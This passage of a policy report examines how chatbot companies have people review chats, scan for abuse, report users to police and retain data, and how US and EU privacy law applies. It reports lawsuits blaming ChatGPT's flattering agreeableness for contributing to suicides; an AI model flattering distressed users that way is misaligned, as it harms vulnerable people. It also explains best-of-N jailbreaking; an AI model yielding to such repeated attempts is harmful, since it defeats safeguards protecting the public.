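Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that this applies to people who switch the training setting on, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers before the review. But Christakis found the setting already on by default in February 2026, so some of these people may never have deliberately chosen it. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic's safety team can also examine chats marked for a safety review.

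None of these companies explains in detail how it picks ordinary chats for review. Feedback makes review more likely at Google, which says trained teams review what users send and that the law sometimes requires this. At OpenAI, a thumbs-down allows the company to train on a conversation even if the user has opted out, so a contractor could presumably read it too.

### What the companies tell users

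404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page, Constantin reports. On that page, OpenAI says a limited number of its staff and "trusted service providers" may access content for several reasons, including to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It says it logs all access and requires these people to have training in security and privacy. OpenAI also advises users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review.

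OpenAI had disclosed human review of chats, so Miranda's claim that it had never explicitly told users about human readers is too strong. King and colleagues had found a mention of human review in OpenAI's policies in 2025. An even earlier Beebom article described reviewers from "trusted service providers" and said that ChatGPT warned people their chats could be reviewed, but only when they first joined.

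OpenAI doesn't disclose human review where most people would look for it. On 15 September 2026, Cornelißen searched OpenAI's help article on training and its European privacy policy and found no explicit statement that people read chats. In November, OpenAI still didn't mention human readers in its instructions for turning off "Improve the model for everyone". Someone deciding whether to leave that setting on could reasonably think only software would process their words. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

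| Service | What the company says about human readers | Where it says so | What the user can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | staff and service providers may access chats to improve models | a help page, December 2026 | review for improvement, by turning off training, except for rated conversations |
| Gemini | people review some saved chats | a line in Gemini, September 2026, and the privacy notice, March 2026 | review for improvement, by turning off Keep Activity, except for feedback |
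| Claude | people review chats from users who allow training | a statement to 404 Media, September 2026 | review for improvement, by turning off training, except for feedback |
| Meta AI | contractors on some projects may see personal information | its privacy policies and AI terms, according to Meta in August 2025 | no general control in May 2025 |

Google has the clearest notice, because users can understand it without knowing anything about training. Google mentions human review in Gemini and tells users in its privacy notice not to enter confidential information they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". But users who refuse human review lose their saved history, and people may still read their chats to protect Google, its users or the public.

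Warning users not to share sensitive information only partly protects them. They can't get useful advice about their headaches without describing them, and users invited to ask about anything will ask about confidential matters. The warning is most useful for details that don't affect the answer, such as a user's surname or employer.

In Europe, the law also requires companies to tell people about such sharing when they collect the data. In the United States, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations and that outside reviewers read millions of chats without users' consent. OpenAI can cite the help page in its defence, though the plaintiffs can fairly ask how many users have seen it.

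### Whether people need to read real chats

The companies have a good argument for using human judges. A chatbot that learns from its users' approval may learn to flatter them, since people often like agreement. An outside reader can recognise that a warm, encouraging reply to someone in a crisis is bad advice, even if the user gave it a thumbs-up. Cox notes that several lawsuits blame ChatGPT's excessive agreeableness for contributing to suicides. Project Lily's reviewers try to reduce that agreeableness, so their work has some value for safety, although separate teams look for threats of harm or self-harm.

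Software can do part of this work, but developers still need people to check its judgments. Some writing tools can do without human readers, as Google showed by building Smart Compose without letting anyone on the project read users' messages. That was easier because Google can compare the few words Smart Compose suggests with what the person actually types, while developers have no such check for a page of advice about headaches.

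It's harder to justify using conversations from people who don't know about the review. OpenAI could pay volunteers to share their chats, which would probably work just as well for faults such as too many emojis. It might not work as well for conversations about suicide or abuse, because few people would volunteer them and those who did might write differently. A company could reserve these conversations for a small, specially trained team and send outside contractors only chats that users had agreed to share.

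Chatbot reviewers are less threatening in one respect than Microsoft's investigators were in 2012. The investigators were looking for evidence against a particular person, while a contractor usually doesn't know whose chat it is and has no reason to find out. Many users worry less about a stranger reading about their marriage than about an employer or a prosecutor doing so. But that depends on the stranger not recognising them, and the memory summaries make recognition more likely.

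OpenAI could reduce the intrusion without ending human review. It could leave out the memory summary when a reviewer is judging only tone, and show only the last few messages when those are enough. Google already asks for permission before it shows outside reviewers the photos and recordings that people save in their search history, and OpenAI and other chatbot companies could do the same for conversations about someone's health.

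## Scanning for abuse, and services built so the provider cannot read

Turning off training in ChatGPT or Claude does not stop staff from reading a chat that safety software flags, and no consumer setting turns that software off. Email and storage companies have scanned for abuse for much longer, and they don't let users opt out either.

### Matching known files

The oldest scans look for malicious software. A mail service calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint, from each attachment and compares it with the hashes of known malicious files. Attackers change their files to avoid a match, so services also look for suspicious code, and some open an attachment on an isolated computer to see what the file does.

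Ordinary hashes don't work well for photographs, because changing a single pixel changes the whole fingerprint. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. Microsoft lets other companies use it to find known images of child sexual abuse. It works in roughly this way:

1. Trained staff at an organisation such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, confirm that an image shows abuse. Software adds its fingerprint to a database.
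2. When someone uploads a picture, the company's software makes a grey copy of it in a standard size.
3. The software divides the copy into a grid and measures how brightness changes within each cell.
4. These measurements become a list of 144 numbers, which is the picture's fingerprint.
5. The software compares the list with those in the database. If one is close enough, the picture counts as a match.
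6. The company reports the match to NCMEC, often after an employee has checked it, and NCMEC passes it to the police.

One way to measure closeness is to add up the squared differences between two lists:

distance = (*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …

Suppose the lists had only three numbers. A known image with the fingerprint (120, 45, 200) and a slightly cropped copy with (122, 44, 199) are at a distance of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. An unrelated picture with (30, 180, 90) is at a distance of 38,425 from the known image.

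Farid has put the chance of a false match at about one in 50 billion. Matching reveals almost nothing about other pictures, since the software checks only whether they resemble something in the database. That makes it one of the least intrusive kinds of scanning, provided the database contains only abuse images. But matching can't find new abuse images, because nobody has added them to the database yet.

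### Judging new pictures

To find new images, companies use classifiers, which learn from examples to estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. A classifier can't determine why someone took a photograph.

In August 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco whose young son had a painful swelling of the genitals. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment in February 2021. The father's phone automatically copied them to Google's servers, and two days later Google closed his account. He lost his email, contacts and family photographs, as well as his phone number, which was with Google's mobile service. The police obtained his searches, location history, messages and files from Google, and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator couldn't reach him by phone or email because Google had cut off both.

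Google still refused to reopen the account. Its human reviewers hadn't noticed signs of a medical problem, and they hadn't seen the nurse's request, which would have explained the pictures. The penalty also went far beyond the suspected offence, because the father lost more than a decade of unrelated correspondence. Google could have blocked the pictures and left him his email while the police investigated. The newspaper found a second father, in Houston, with a similar story.

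On 31 October 2017, Google Docs locked some people out of their own files and showed a notice that the files broke Google's rules. One of them was a journalist working on an article about wildlife crime. Google explained that a faulty software update had wrongly flagged a small percentage of documents as abusive, and it restored access the same day. Nobody had necessarily read the documents, but many users learned for the first time that software was checking their private drafts and could block them.

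OpenAI released a new image classifier to selected companies on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that partners who tested it early caught as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, and that each flag was twice as likely to be correct. The second figure follows from the first. If an older tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, 10% of its flags were correct. If a new tool finds the same 100 with 520 flags, 19% are correct. But a doubling could equally be a rise from 1% to 2%, so the companies still need human reviewers.

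ChatGPT now responds to requests for sexual material about children with a warning, directions to specialised support and a 24-hour suspension. Repeat offenders risk losing their accounts permanently. Unlike the father in San Francisco, users at least get a chance to correct a mistake before that happens.

### What a chatbot's classifiers look for

Chatbot companies match uploaded pictures too, but they also need to judge text, and almost every chat is new. OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, image matching and blocklists among the company's tools. OpenAI uses them to look for signs of threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development and attempts to get around the safeguards, and it considers how an account behaves as well as what its owner types.

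The company sets the score at which a classifier flags a chat. With a lower threshold, staff read more innocent chats but miss fewer dangerous ones. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its software had sometimes failed to block harmful replies because a classifier underestimated how serious they were.

Even a very good classifier mostly flags innocent people when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1,200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning violence. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce

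1,188 correct flags and about 1.2 million false ones,

so roughly one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any search for rare behaviour among a very large number of people.

At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged chats in context, including earlier conversations and patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. A ban may extend to the person's other accounts, and users can appeal. If the man with the headaches wrote in anger that he could kill his neurologist, a reviewer might read weeks of his medical history before deciding that he didn't mean it.

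OpenAI has since automated more of this. On 30 October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat in which the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such endings, OpenAI may pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) disclosed that the company might report users to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. The disclosure was in the middle of a long post about mental health, and Al-Sibai described people as "incensed" when they noticed it.

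Six months later OpenAI faced the opposite criticism. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, according to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account the previous June but hadn't told the police.

On 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister. O'Leary (2026) wrote that software had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it, but they hadn't found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria with advice from mental-health and law-enforcement experts. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for staff to refer the case. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account.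 O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed.

OpenAI also changed its wording. In August 2025 it said it "may" refer an imminent threat to law enforcement. In April 2026 it wrote that "we notify law enforcement" when a risk is imminent and credible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised that month for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law-journal article, points out that American and Canadian laws permit emergency disclosures to officials but don't require them.

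| Date | OpenAI's practice |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | bans the future shooter's account but finds no credible, imminent plan to report |
| August 2025 | discloses that it may report imminent threats to others, but not self-harm |
| February 2026 | says it has relaxed its criteria, so that a user need not state a target, means and timing |
| April 2026 | says it does notify the police of imminent and credible risks to others |
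| October 2026 | discloses more than 200 referrals between July and September |

Two hundred referrals in three months is about one for every six million weekly users, so police reports are very rare. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't break the number down by country, compare it with earlier quarters or disclose how many referrals led to charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including any of these details.

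A case that OpenAI cites as a success illustrates the difficulty. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI had told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If the plan was real, OpenAI may have saved the boy's life. But investigators need both sides of a conversation, because a violent sentence can mean something different if the chatbot had suggested writing a thriller.

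Anthropic also reports users. In October 2026 the police in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes the same steps as at OpenAI. Software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible. The sheriff said she had used Claude like a diary. In December, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reported that Anthropic had given the FBI data about a man in South Korea who had threatened the company's headquarters in a chat. The police visited him and found no dangerous materials. Anthropic couldn't have known what he had at home, so this doesn't make its report unreasonable.

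OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports of child abuse material between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. In the same period, it received only 28 emergency requests from governments for user data.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some businesses pay for *zero data retention*, which means the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the replies. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required prompts and replies to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered them, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

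Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one succeeds. If each version has a 0.5% chance, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 works is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

Software that checks each request without storing it may miss abuse spread across sessions, such as a spying operation that asks about a company's software in one session and about remote access in another. Anthropic said that thieves had used its customers' stolen passwords, which was hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time.

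The new rule didn't change consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored those chats, and it didn't affect most business customers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets automatic deletion within 30 days as the normal rule for developers, so the new rule mainly removed an exception. For the businesses it did affect, Anthropic promised that staff could read stored text only through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and that a tamper-proof log would record each access.

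The businesses that lost the exception objected strongly. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says the requirement overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, hospitals and law firms found the models difficult or impossible to use with confidential records, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and accepted "real risks to our business success" in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

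In August 2026, OpenAI began testing an alternative for these customers called Private Safety Processing. It looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal, without the text. The text stays on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

Two weeks later, after talking to more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer can decide who reviews flagged activity. Until the system is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to those of November 2026, still makes 30-day retention the default and describes zero retention as a temporary arrangement for selected customers. The headline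 of Willing's article therefore goes too far in calling this the end of the requirement.

Both companies had argued that detecting misuse requires context over time, and both found a way to get that context without holding the customer's text themselves. Neither has offered this to individuals, so a bank can ask Fable about a loan without Anthropic keeping the question, but a person can't do the same when asking about his headaches. Axios notes that OpenAI's system excludes even the paid consumer plans.

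### Email and files the provider can't read

*End-to-end encryption* prevents the provider from reading messages, whatever its policy. The sender's device scrambles a message with a key that anyone may know, and only a second key, which the recipient controls, can unscramble it. The provider carries and stores the scrambled text, but can't scan the message, train on it, use it to choose ads or show it to staff.

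Proton Mail, a Swiss service, works this way for messages between its own users. But if the man with the headaches sends an ordinary email from Proton to his sister's Gmail address, Google receives a readable copy. Her reply reaches Proton in readable form, and Proton's software checks it for spam before encrypting it with his key. Proton can also see addresses and subject lines, so it could read a diagnosis he put in the subject line.

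Apple tried to combine encryption with detection. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photographs with known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. Apple would be able to examine an account's matches only once there were about 30. The threshold was meant to protect innocent people from false matches. If one photograph in a million matches wrongly, a person with 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of at least one false match, but almost no chance of 30. Apple estimated the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

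Critics accepted the aim but objected to putting the scanner on people's own phones. A government could order Apple to add other pictures to the database, such as political posters, and users couldn't check which images the fingerprints represented. Within two weeks researchers had produced two different images with the same fingerprint under Apple's method. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It then offered optional end-to-end encryption for most of iCloud, including photos and backups but not email. In 2023 Apple defended dropping the plan with arguments much like its critics', warning of a "slippery slope".

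### Chatbots in sealed hardware

End-to-end encryption alone doesn't suit a chatbot, because the model has to process the user's question. In principle, *homomorphic encryption* solves this by letting a computer calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. Apple uses it for small tasks, such as recognising a landmark in a photograph, but it has been far too slow for a large language model.

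The practical alternative is to decrypt the question only inside hardware that the company's staff can't look into. Special processors encrypt the part of the computer's memory where this happens. Before sending anything, the user's device asks the server for *attestation*, a signed statement from the chip identifying the software it is running. If that software is on a published list of approved software, the device encrypts the question so that only that server can decrypt it. The server answers and then erases the text.

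Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI tasks too large for a phone. Meta has built one for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, starting with features on its Pixel phones. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, applies the idea to whole conversations. Anthropic published research in 2025 on a similar design, which could also protect its models from theft. Proton's chatbot, Lumo, uses a simpler design that encrypts saved chats with the user's key but processes each question in readable form on Proton's ordinary servers.

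| Design | What it is meant to prevent | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proton Mail, between Proton users | Proton reading the body of a message | Proton's app, both people's devices and the recipient |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple keeping or reading a request | Apple's chips, and the outside experts who inspect its published software |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's staff reading a request | Google's chips and software |
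| Lumo | Proton reading saved chats | Proton not to copy a question while the model answers it |
| Confer | the company reading chats, saved or in progress | the chipmakers, and Confer's published code |
| Anthropic's research design | staff or intruders reading text outside a small protected area | the chips and the software inside that area |

Sealed hardware can be breached. TEE.fail, an attack American researchers published in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD chips. This is a serious weakness if the user's main fear is the company that houses the server. Even so, an employee would have to tamper with a machine instead of opening a file, and doing that for millions of users without anyone noticing would be much harder.

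### Christakis's Sealed Mode

Christakis doesn't propose sealing every conversation. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, argues that chatbots should have at least one clearly labelled space for the most sensitive subjects, beginning with health and mental health. This *Sealed Mode* would combine six protections:

- no training on the chats, apart from narrow safety exceptions that the company defines in advance
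- a separate memory, which the user can see and delete and which never affects other chats
- no ads in the space, and no use of its contents to choose ads elsewhere
- short storage, with quick deletion by default
- no routine human reading, and clear rules for exceptions
- strict limits on staff access, with permanent logs and regular outside checks

Staff and safety systems can still have access to a temporary chat, whereas Sealed Mode would restrict the company's own access. Sealed Mode could also remember a patient's earlier symptoms, a task temporary chats are poorly suited to. Christakis wants technical limits to replace promises where possible, and cites Apple's and Meta's systems as evidence that companies can build them. He insists on some independent verification, but leaves open whether regulators, certification bodies or the companies themselves should check compliance.

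It is hardest to decide when staff may read a sealed chat, because people discuss suicide, abuse and violent thoughts in the chats that Christakis wants to seal. Unless software can send worrying chats to a reviewer, nobody at the company will learn of a planned killing, but the protection then depends on how often chats are sent. A company that offers such a mode should therefore publish how many sealed chats its staff open, and why.

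### How much detection is worth giving up

The case for scanning is strongest for known images of child abuse. The children in them have a privacy interest too, and are harmed again each time someone shares the pictures. Encryption makes abuse harder to detect. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, after Meta had begun encrypting Messenger by default. Much of the fall came from a new way of grouping related reports, but NCMEC still counted about seven million fewer incidents.

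The case for scanning is weaker for private text, because there is no list of known sentences that prove a crime. A person frightened by their own violent thoughts may need to describe them to get help, and may say nothing if a stranger could call the police. Nobody has measured how many people stay silent for this reason, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about its referrals to show how much violence they prevent.

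A safety classifier could also run inside sealed hardware, where it could block requests for help planning an attack and show the user where to find support, without alerting anyone else. That would prevent the chatbot from making an attack easier, but it wouldn't warn a victim. OpenAI's ban in June 2025 didn't warn victims either, and the shooter went on to use another account.

On balance, companies should still offer a sealed space for health. Someone determined to avoid detection can already download a capable model and run it on their own computer, where no company scans anything. Sealed Mode would most help people who use the ordinary apps and don't know how to run a model themselves. Companies could still match uploaded pictures against known abuse images before a chat enters the sealed space. This would keep the most accurate form of detection, and the father in San Francisco could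 have asked about his son's swelling without having his photographs run through a classifier.

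## The laws that protect an email and a chat

Lawmakers in America and Europe wrote their rules on private messages mainly to stop outsiders from intercepting them. Those rules suit email, where a provider such as Google carries messages addressed to someone else, but they suit chatbots badly because the company that might misuse a message is also its recipient.

### The Gmail ruling of 2013

The main American law on messages in transit is the Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to electronic messages in 1986. It forbids using a device to acquire the contents of a message in transit. But a provider may use its own equipment "in the ordinary course of its business", and an interception is legal if one party has agreed to it beforehand.

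Google relied on both exceptions when Gmail users, and people who had written to them, sued over its scanning of emails to choose ads and build profiles. Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both defences in September 2013 (*In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation*). At that stage she had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, so she didn't decide whether Google had broken the law.

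Google argued that reading email to choose ads was an ordinary part of its business. Koh replied that "ordinary" had to exclude something, and that the exception covered only interceptions that help to deliver a message or are incidental to delivering it. In an earlier case, a court excused the internet provider EarthLink, which had kept receiving mail for a closed account, because it could not send the messages back. The plaintiffs said that Google could deliver mail without reading it for ads, and that it filtered spam and viruses with separate software. Google warned that Koh's reading would endanger features such as search and spam control. Koh thought that some of these features were part of providing email, and that Google could ask users to agree to the rest.

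Koh also couldn't find that Gmail users had agreed to the scanning. In its 2007 terms, Google reserved a right to screen content, but in a passage about objectionable material. It also wrote that ads "may" draw on stored information, which didn't tell users that they would. In its privacy policy, Google listed "user communications to Google" among the things it collected, which a reader could take to exclude emails to anyone else. The same phrase would cover a chat with Gemini, because the chat is a communication to Google.

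People outside Gmail hadn't accepted any terms, but Google argued that everyone who sends email knows that computers process it. Koh answered that a sender accepts that the recipient may record the message, but not that the recipient's email provider may intercept it for any purpose it likes. By that reasoning, the man with the headaches accepts the risk that his sister will record his email, but not that her provider will intercept it. When he writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI is the recipient, as his sister is when he emails her.

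### How the Gmail cases ended

In March 2014 Koh refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, which would have covered hundreds of millions of people, according to *Privacy Class Action Against Google Denied* (O'Loughlin, 2014). Some users might have learned of the scanning from Google's notices or elsewhere and accepted it, while others might not have known about it. Koh wrote that individual questions about who knew and consented would "overwhelm any common questions", Courthouse News reported. The plaintiffs dropped their remaining claims by July.

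The decision makes it harder for users to sue together when a company scatters its disclosures over many pages, because different users will have seen different disclosures.

Daniel Matera's lawyers avoided this problem in 2015 by suing only on behalf of people who had never had a Google email account and so had never accepted Gmail's terms. Google asked Koh to reconsider her reading of the business exception, and she refused in *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016). She noted that Google had stopped scanning school accounts for ads in 2014, so it could evidently run Gmail without such scanning. Another judge in the same court, Paul Grewal, had read the exception more broadly in 2013, to cover a provider's customary and routine practices. Koh objected that this reading would let a company exempt itself from the law by adopting any profitable practice and calling it routine.

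Google first offered to settle by scanning for ads only after a message had reached the inbox. Koh rejected this in March 2017. Fortune reported that she found the settlement didn't properly explain how Google would scan messages in transit for security and later search them for advertising data. Under the second settlement, Google could not process a message for advertising before the user could retrieve it, according to MediaPost's *Google Agrees To Court Order Restricting Email Scans*. Koh gave final approval in February 2018, as MLex's *Judge grants final approval to second settlement in Gmail privacy case* (2018) reported.

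No appeals court in these cases decided whether the scanning was legal. The settlements also show how narrow the Wiretap Act is, since much depended on whether Google read a message just before or just after delivering it. Most people would care much more about what Google did with the contents.

### Whether a company can intercept a message sent to it

The Wiretap Act allows a party to a conversation to record it, unless the party does so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. A person who types into ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI, so OpenAI probably isn't intercepting the text when it receives and stores it. California's wiretapping law is stricter about outsiders, because everyone in the conversation has to consent, but the state's courts have also generally held that a party to a conversation doesn't count as eavesdropping on it.

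For this reason, some lawsuits over chatbots concern the sharing of users' data with outside companies. In May 2026 Saje Lim, a Californian, alleged that tracking code on ChatGPT's website had sent users' questions and identifying details to Meta and Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). A *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed against OpenAI eight days later also relies on federal and California wiretap law, and accuses the company of disclosing private information without consent.

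In August, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a case of this kind, arguing that the plaintiff was attacking ordinary website analytics and had consented by using ChatGPT, Facebook and Google, whose terms disclose their practices, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). Under Koh's approach, the consent defence depends on whether the terms described this particular use. The federal claim has a further weakness, because it fails if one party to the chat consented. OpenAI is a party, so it could argue that it consented when it installed the code.

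Courts have said more about AI that listens while people talk to somebody else. The table draws on Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), Wen and Wealth Solutions Report's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became a Liability*.

| AI service | Conversation | Ruling | Source |
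|---|---|---|---|
| Google's call-centre AI | callers and Google's business customers | February 2025: California claims go on | Goodwin |
| ConverseNow's ordering assistant | a caller and Domino's | August 2025: California claims go on | Duane Morris |
| RingCentral's phone service | callers and dental clinics | January 2026: federal claim dismissed | Wen |
| Otter.ai's meeting notetaker | people in online meetings | August 2026: federal and main California claims go on | Wealth Solutions Report |

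All four rulings came early in the cases, before anyone had proved what the companies did. The judges in California have had to decide when an AI supplier counts as an outsider. Under the *extension* test, the supplier is only a tool of the business that hired it, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the *capability* test, which the judge in the ConverseNow case chose, the supplier is an outsider if it could use the conversation that way. Another court allowed a claim over undisclosed AI analysis of calls, in line with two earlier decisions in California (Holland & Knight, 2026).

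The Illinois court that heard the RingCentral case came closest to ruling on training. Wen reports that it held that analysing calls was part of the phone service and that refining the AI with call data was "at minimum incidental" to it, a much more generous reading than Koh's. But according to JD Supra's *When AI Answers the Phone*, the plaintiff has since amended the complaint to argue that the AI is an optional extra and that RingCentral uses patients' calls to train its own models.

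Otter.ai argued that its notetaker only served the person who had invited it to the meeting, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*. The judge let the eavesdropping claims continue but dismissed a claim about unauthorised access to computers, according to *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026). In *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, Dinzeo (2026) thinks the ruling offers clues for similar claims against ChatGPT and Grok. Those clues are limited because Otter joined a conversation between other people, which ChatGPT usually doesn't do.

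These rules can protect the same words in one place and not in another. Suppose the man asks about painkillers in a chat window on a pharmacy's website, and another company's AI answers. Under California law, the AI company might be eavesdropping on his conversation with the pharmacy. If he asks ChatGPT directly, he is talking to the company that runs it, so no outsider is involved.

In federal court, though, a plaintiff must also show a concrete injury, as the users who sued over Gemini in Gmail found. So a company's capabilities may make it an outsider under California law without giving anyone the right to sue it in federal court.

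### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chats

A second 1986 law, the Stored Communications Act, protects stored messages. It restricts what two kinds of provider may disclose (Congressional Research Service, 2022). An *electronic communication service*, such as an email provider, lets people send and receive messages. A *remote computing service* stores or processes data for the public.

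In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that chatbots are at least one of these kinds of service and that prompts and replies are protected contents. Courts have treated the data people send to websites as electronic communications for more than twenty years, even though only a computer answers. Pfefferkorn also cites Pell and Salgado, who argue that a prompt can qualify as an electronic communication even if no other person takes part. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of service.

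The federal government may agree too, since an agent cited the act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have just copied the wording from an application about email. Courts have had little chance so far to apply the act's definitions to AI companies.

The strongest reason for doubt is a condition in the act. According to the text reproduced by Combs Waterkotte, the act protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider holds them solely to store or process them for the customer and isn't authorised to access them for other services. A consumer who leaves training on lets OpenAI use a chat for more than answering it. A court could therefore decide that the protection doesn't cover the chat, at least if OpenAI counts only as a remote computing service. In 2024 a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about messages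 held by Snap and Meta, though the state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision.

If courts applied that reasoning to chatbots, someone who had turned training off would have a stronger claim to the act's protection from outsiders than someone who had left it on. This result, which Congress could hardly have intended in 1986, is a good reason to rewrite the definitions. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose replacing the act's patchwork of exceptions with a single rule requiring the government to get a warrant for any content.

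OpenAI already requires a warrant before it gives the police a user's chats, while xAI's published policy also mentions subpoenas, which are easier to obtain. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about location data. Best Lawyers argues that the decision weakens the government's claim that people give up their privacy in whatever they type into a company's system.

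Even if the act fully covers chats, it mainly restricts disclosure to others. It doesn't stop OpenAI from reading the chats it stores or training on them.

### Europe's confidentiality rule and its exception

European law has a stricter rule. Under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, nobody except the users may listen to, store or otherwise intercept a communication without their consent, with limited exceptions such as the storage needed to deliver it. Since December 2020, the rule has applied to webmail and messaging apps as well as telephone companies.

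That extension cast doubt on the legality of scanning email for images of child abuse, so in 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exception for messaging, webmail and internet calls, which it later extended to 3 April 2026. The European Commission proposed prolonging the exception again, but Parliament wanted a shorter and narrower extension. After talks with the member states failed, Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* reported that the exception had lapsed.

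For more than three months, providers had no such exception. The member states adopted a new position on 2 July, according to the Council of the EU, and Parliament voted for an amended version a week later. The Council completed the process on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*.

The restored exception lasts until 3 April 2028 and lets providers scan messages that aren't end-to-end encrypted. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators on a permanent law have provisionally excluded encrypted messages from it too. They still disagree about whether providers should be allowed to look for new images and for adults grooming children, and whether a judge must approve the scanning of particular targets. Their next meeting is due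 on 8 December 2026.

A chat with a machine probably falls outside both the confidentiality rule and the exception. The exception covers certain services that the Council of the EU calls "interpersonal communications services". European telecoms law defines these as services for exchanges between a limited number of people, who choose the recipients, whereas an ordinary chat with Claude involves only one person. The definition also excludes websites and exchanges between machines.

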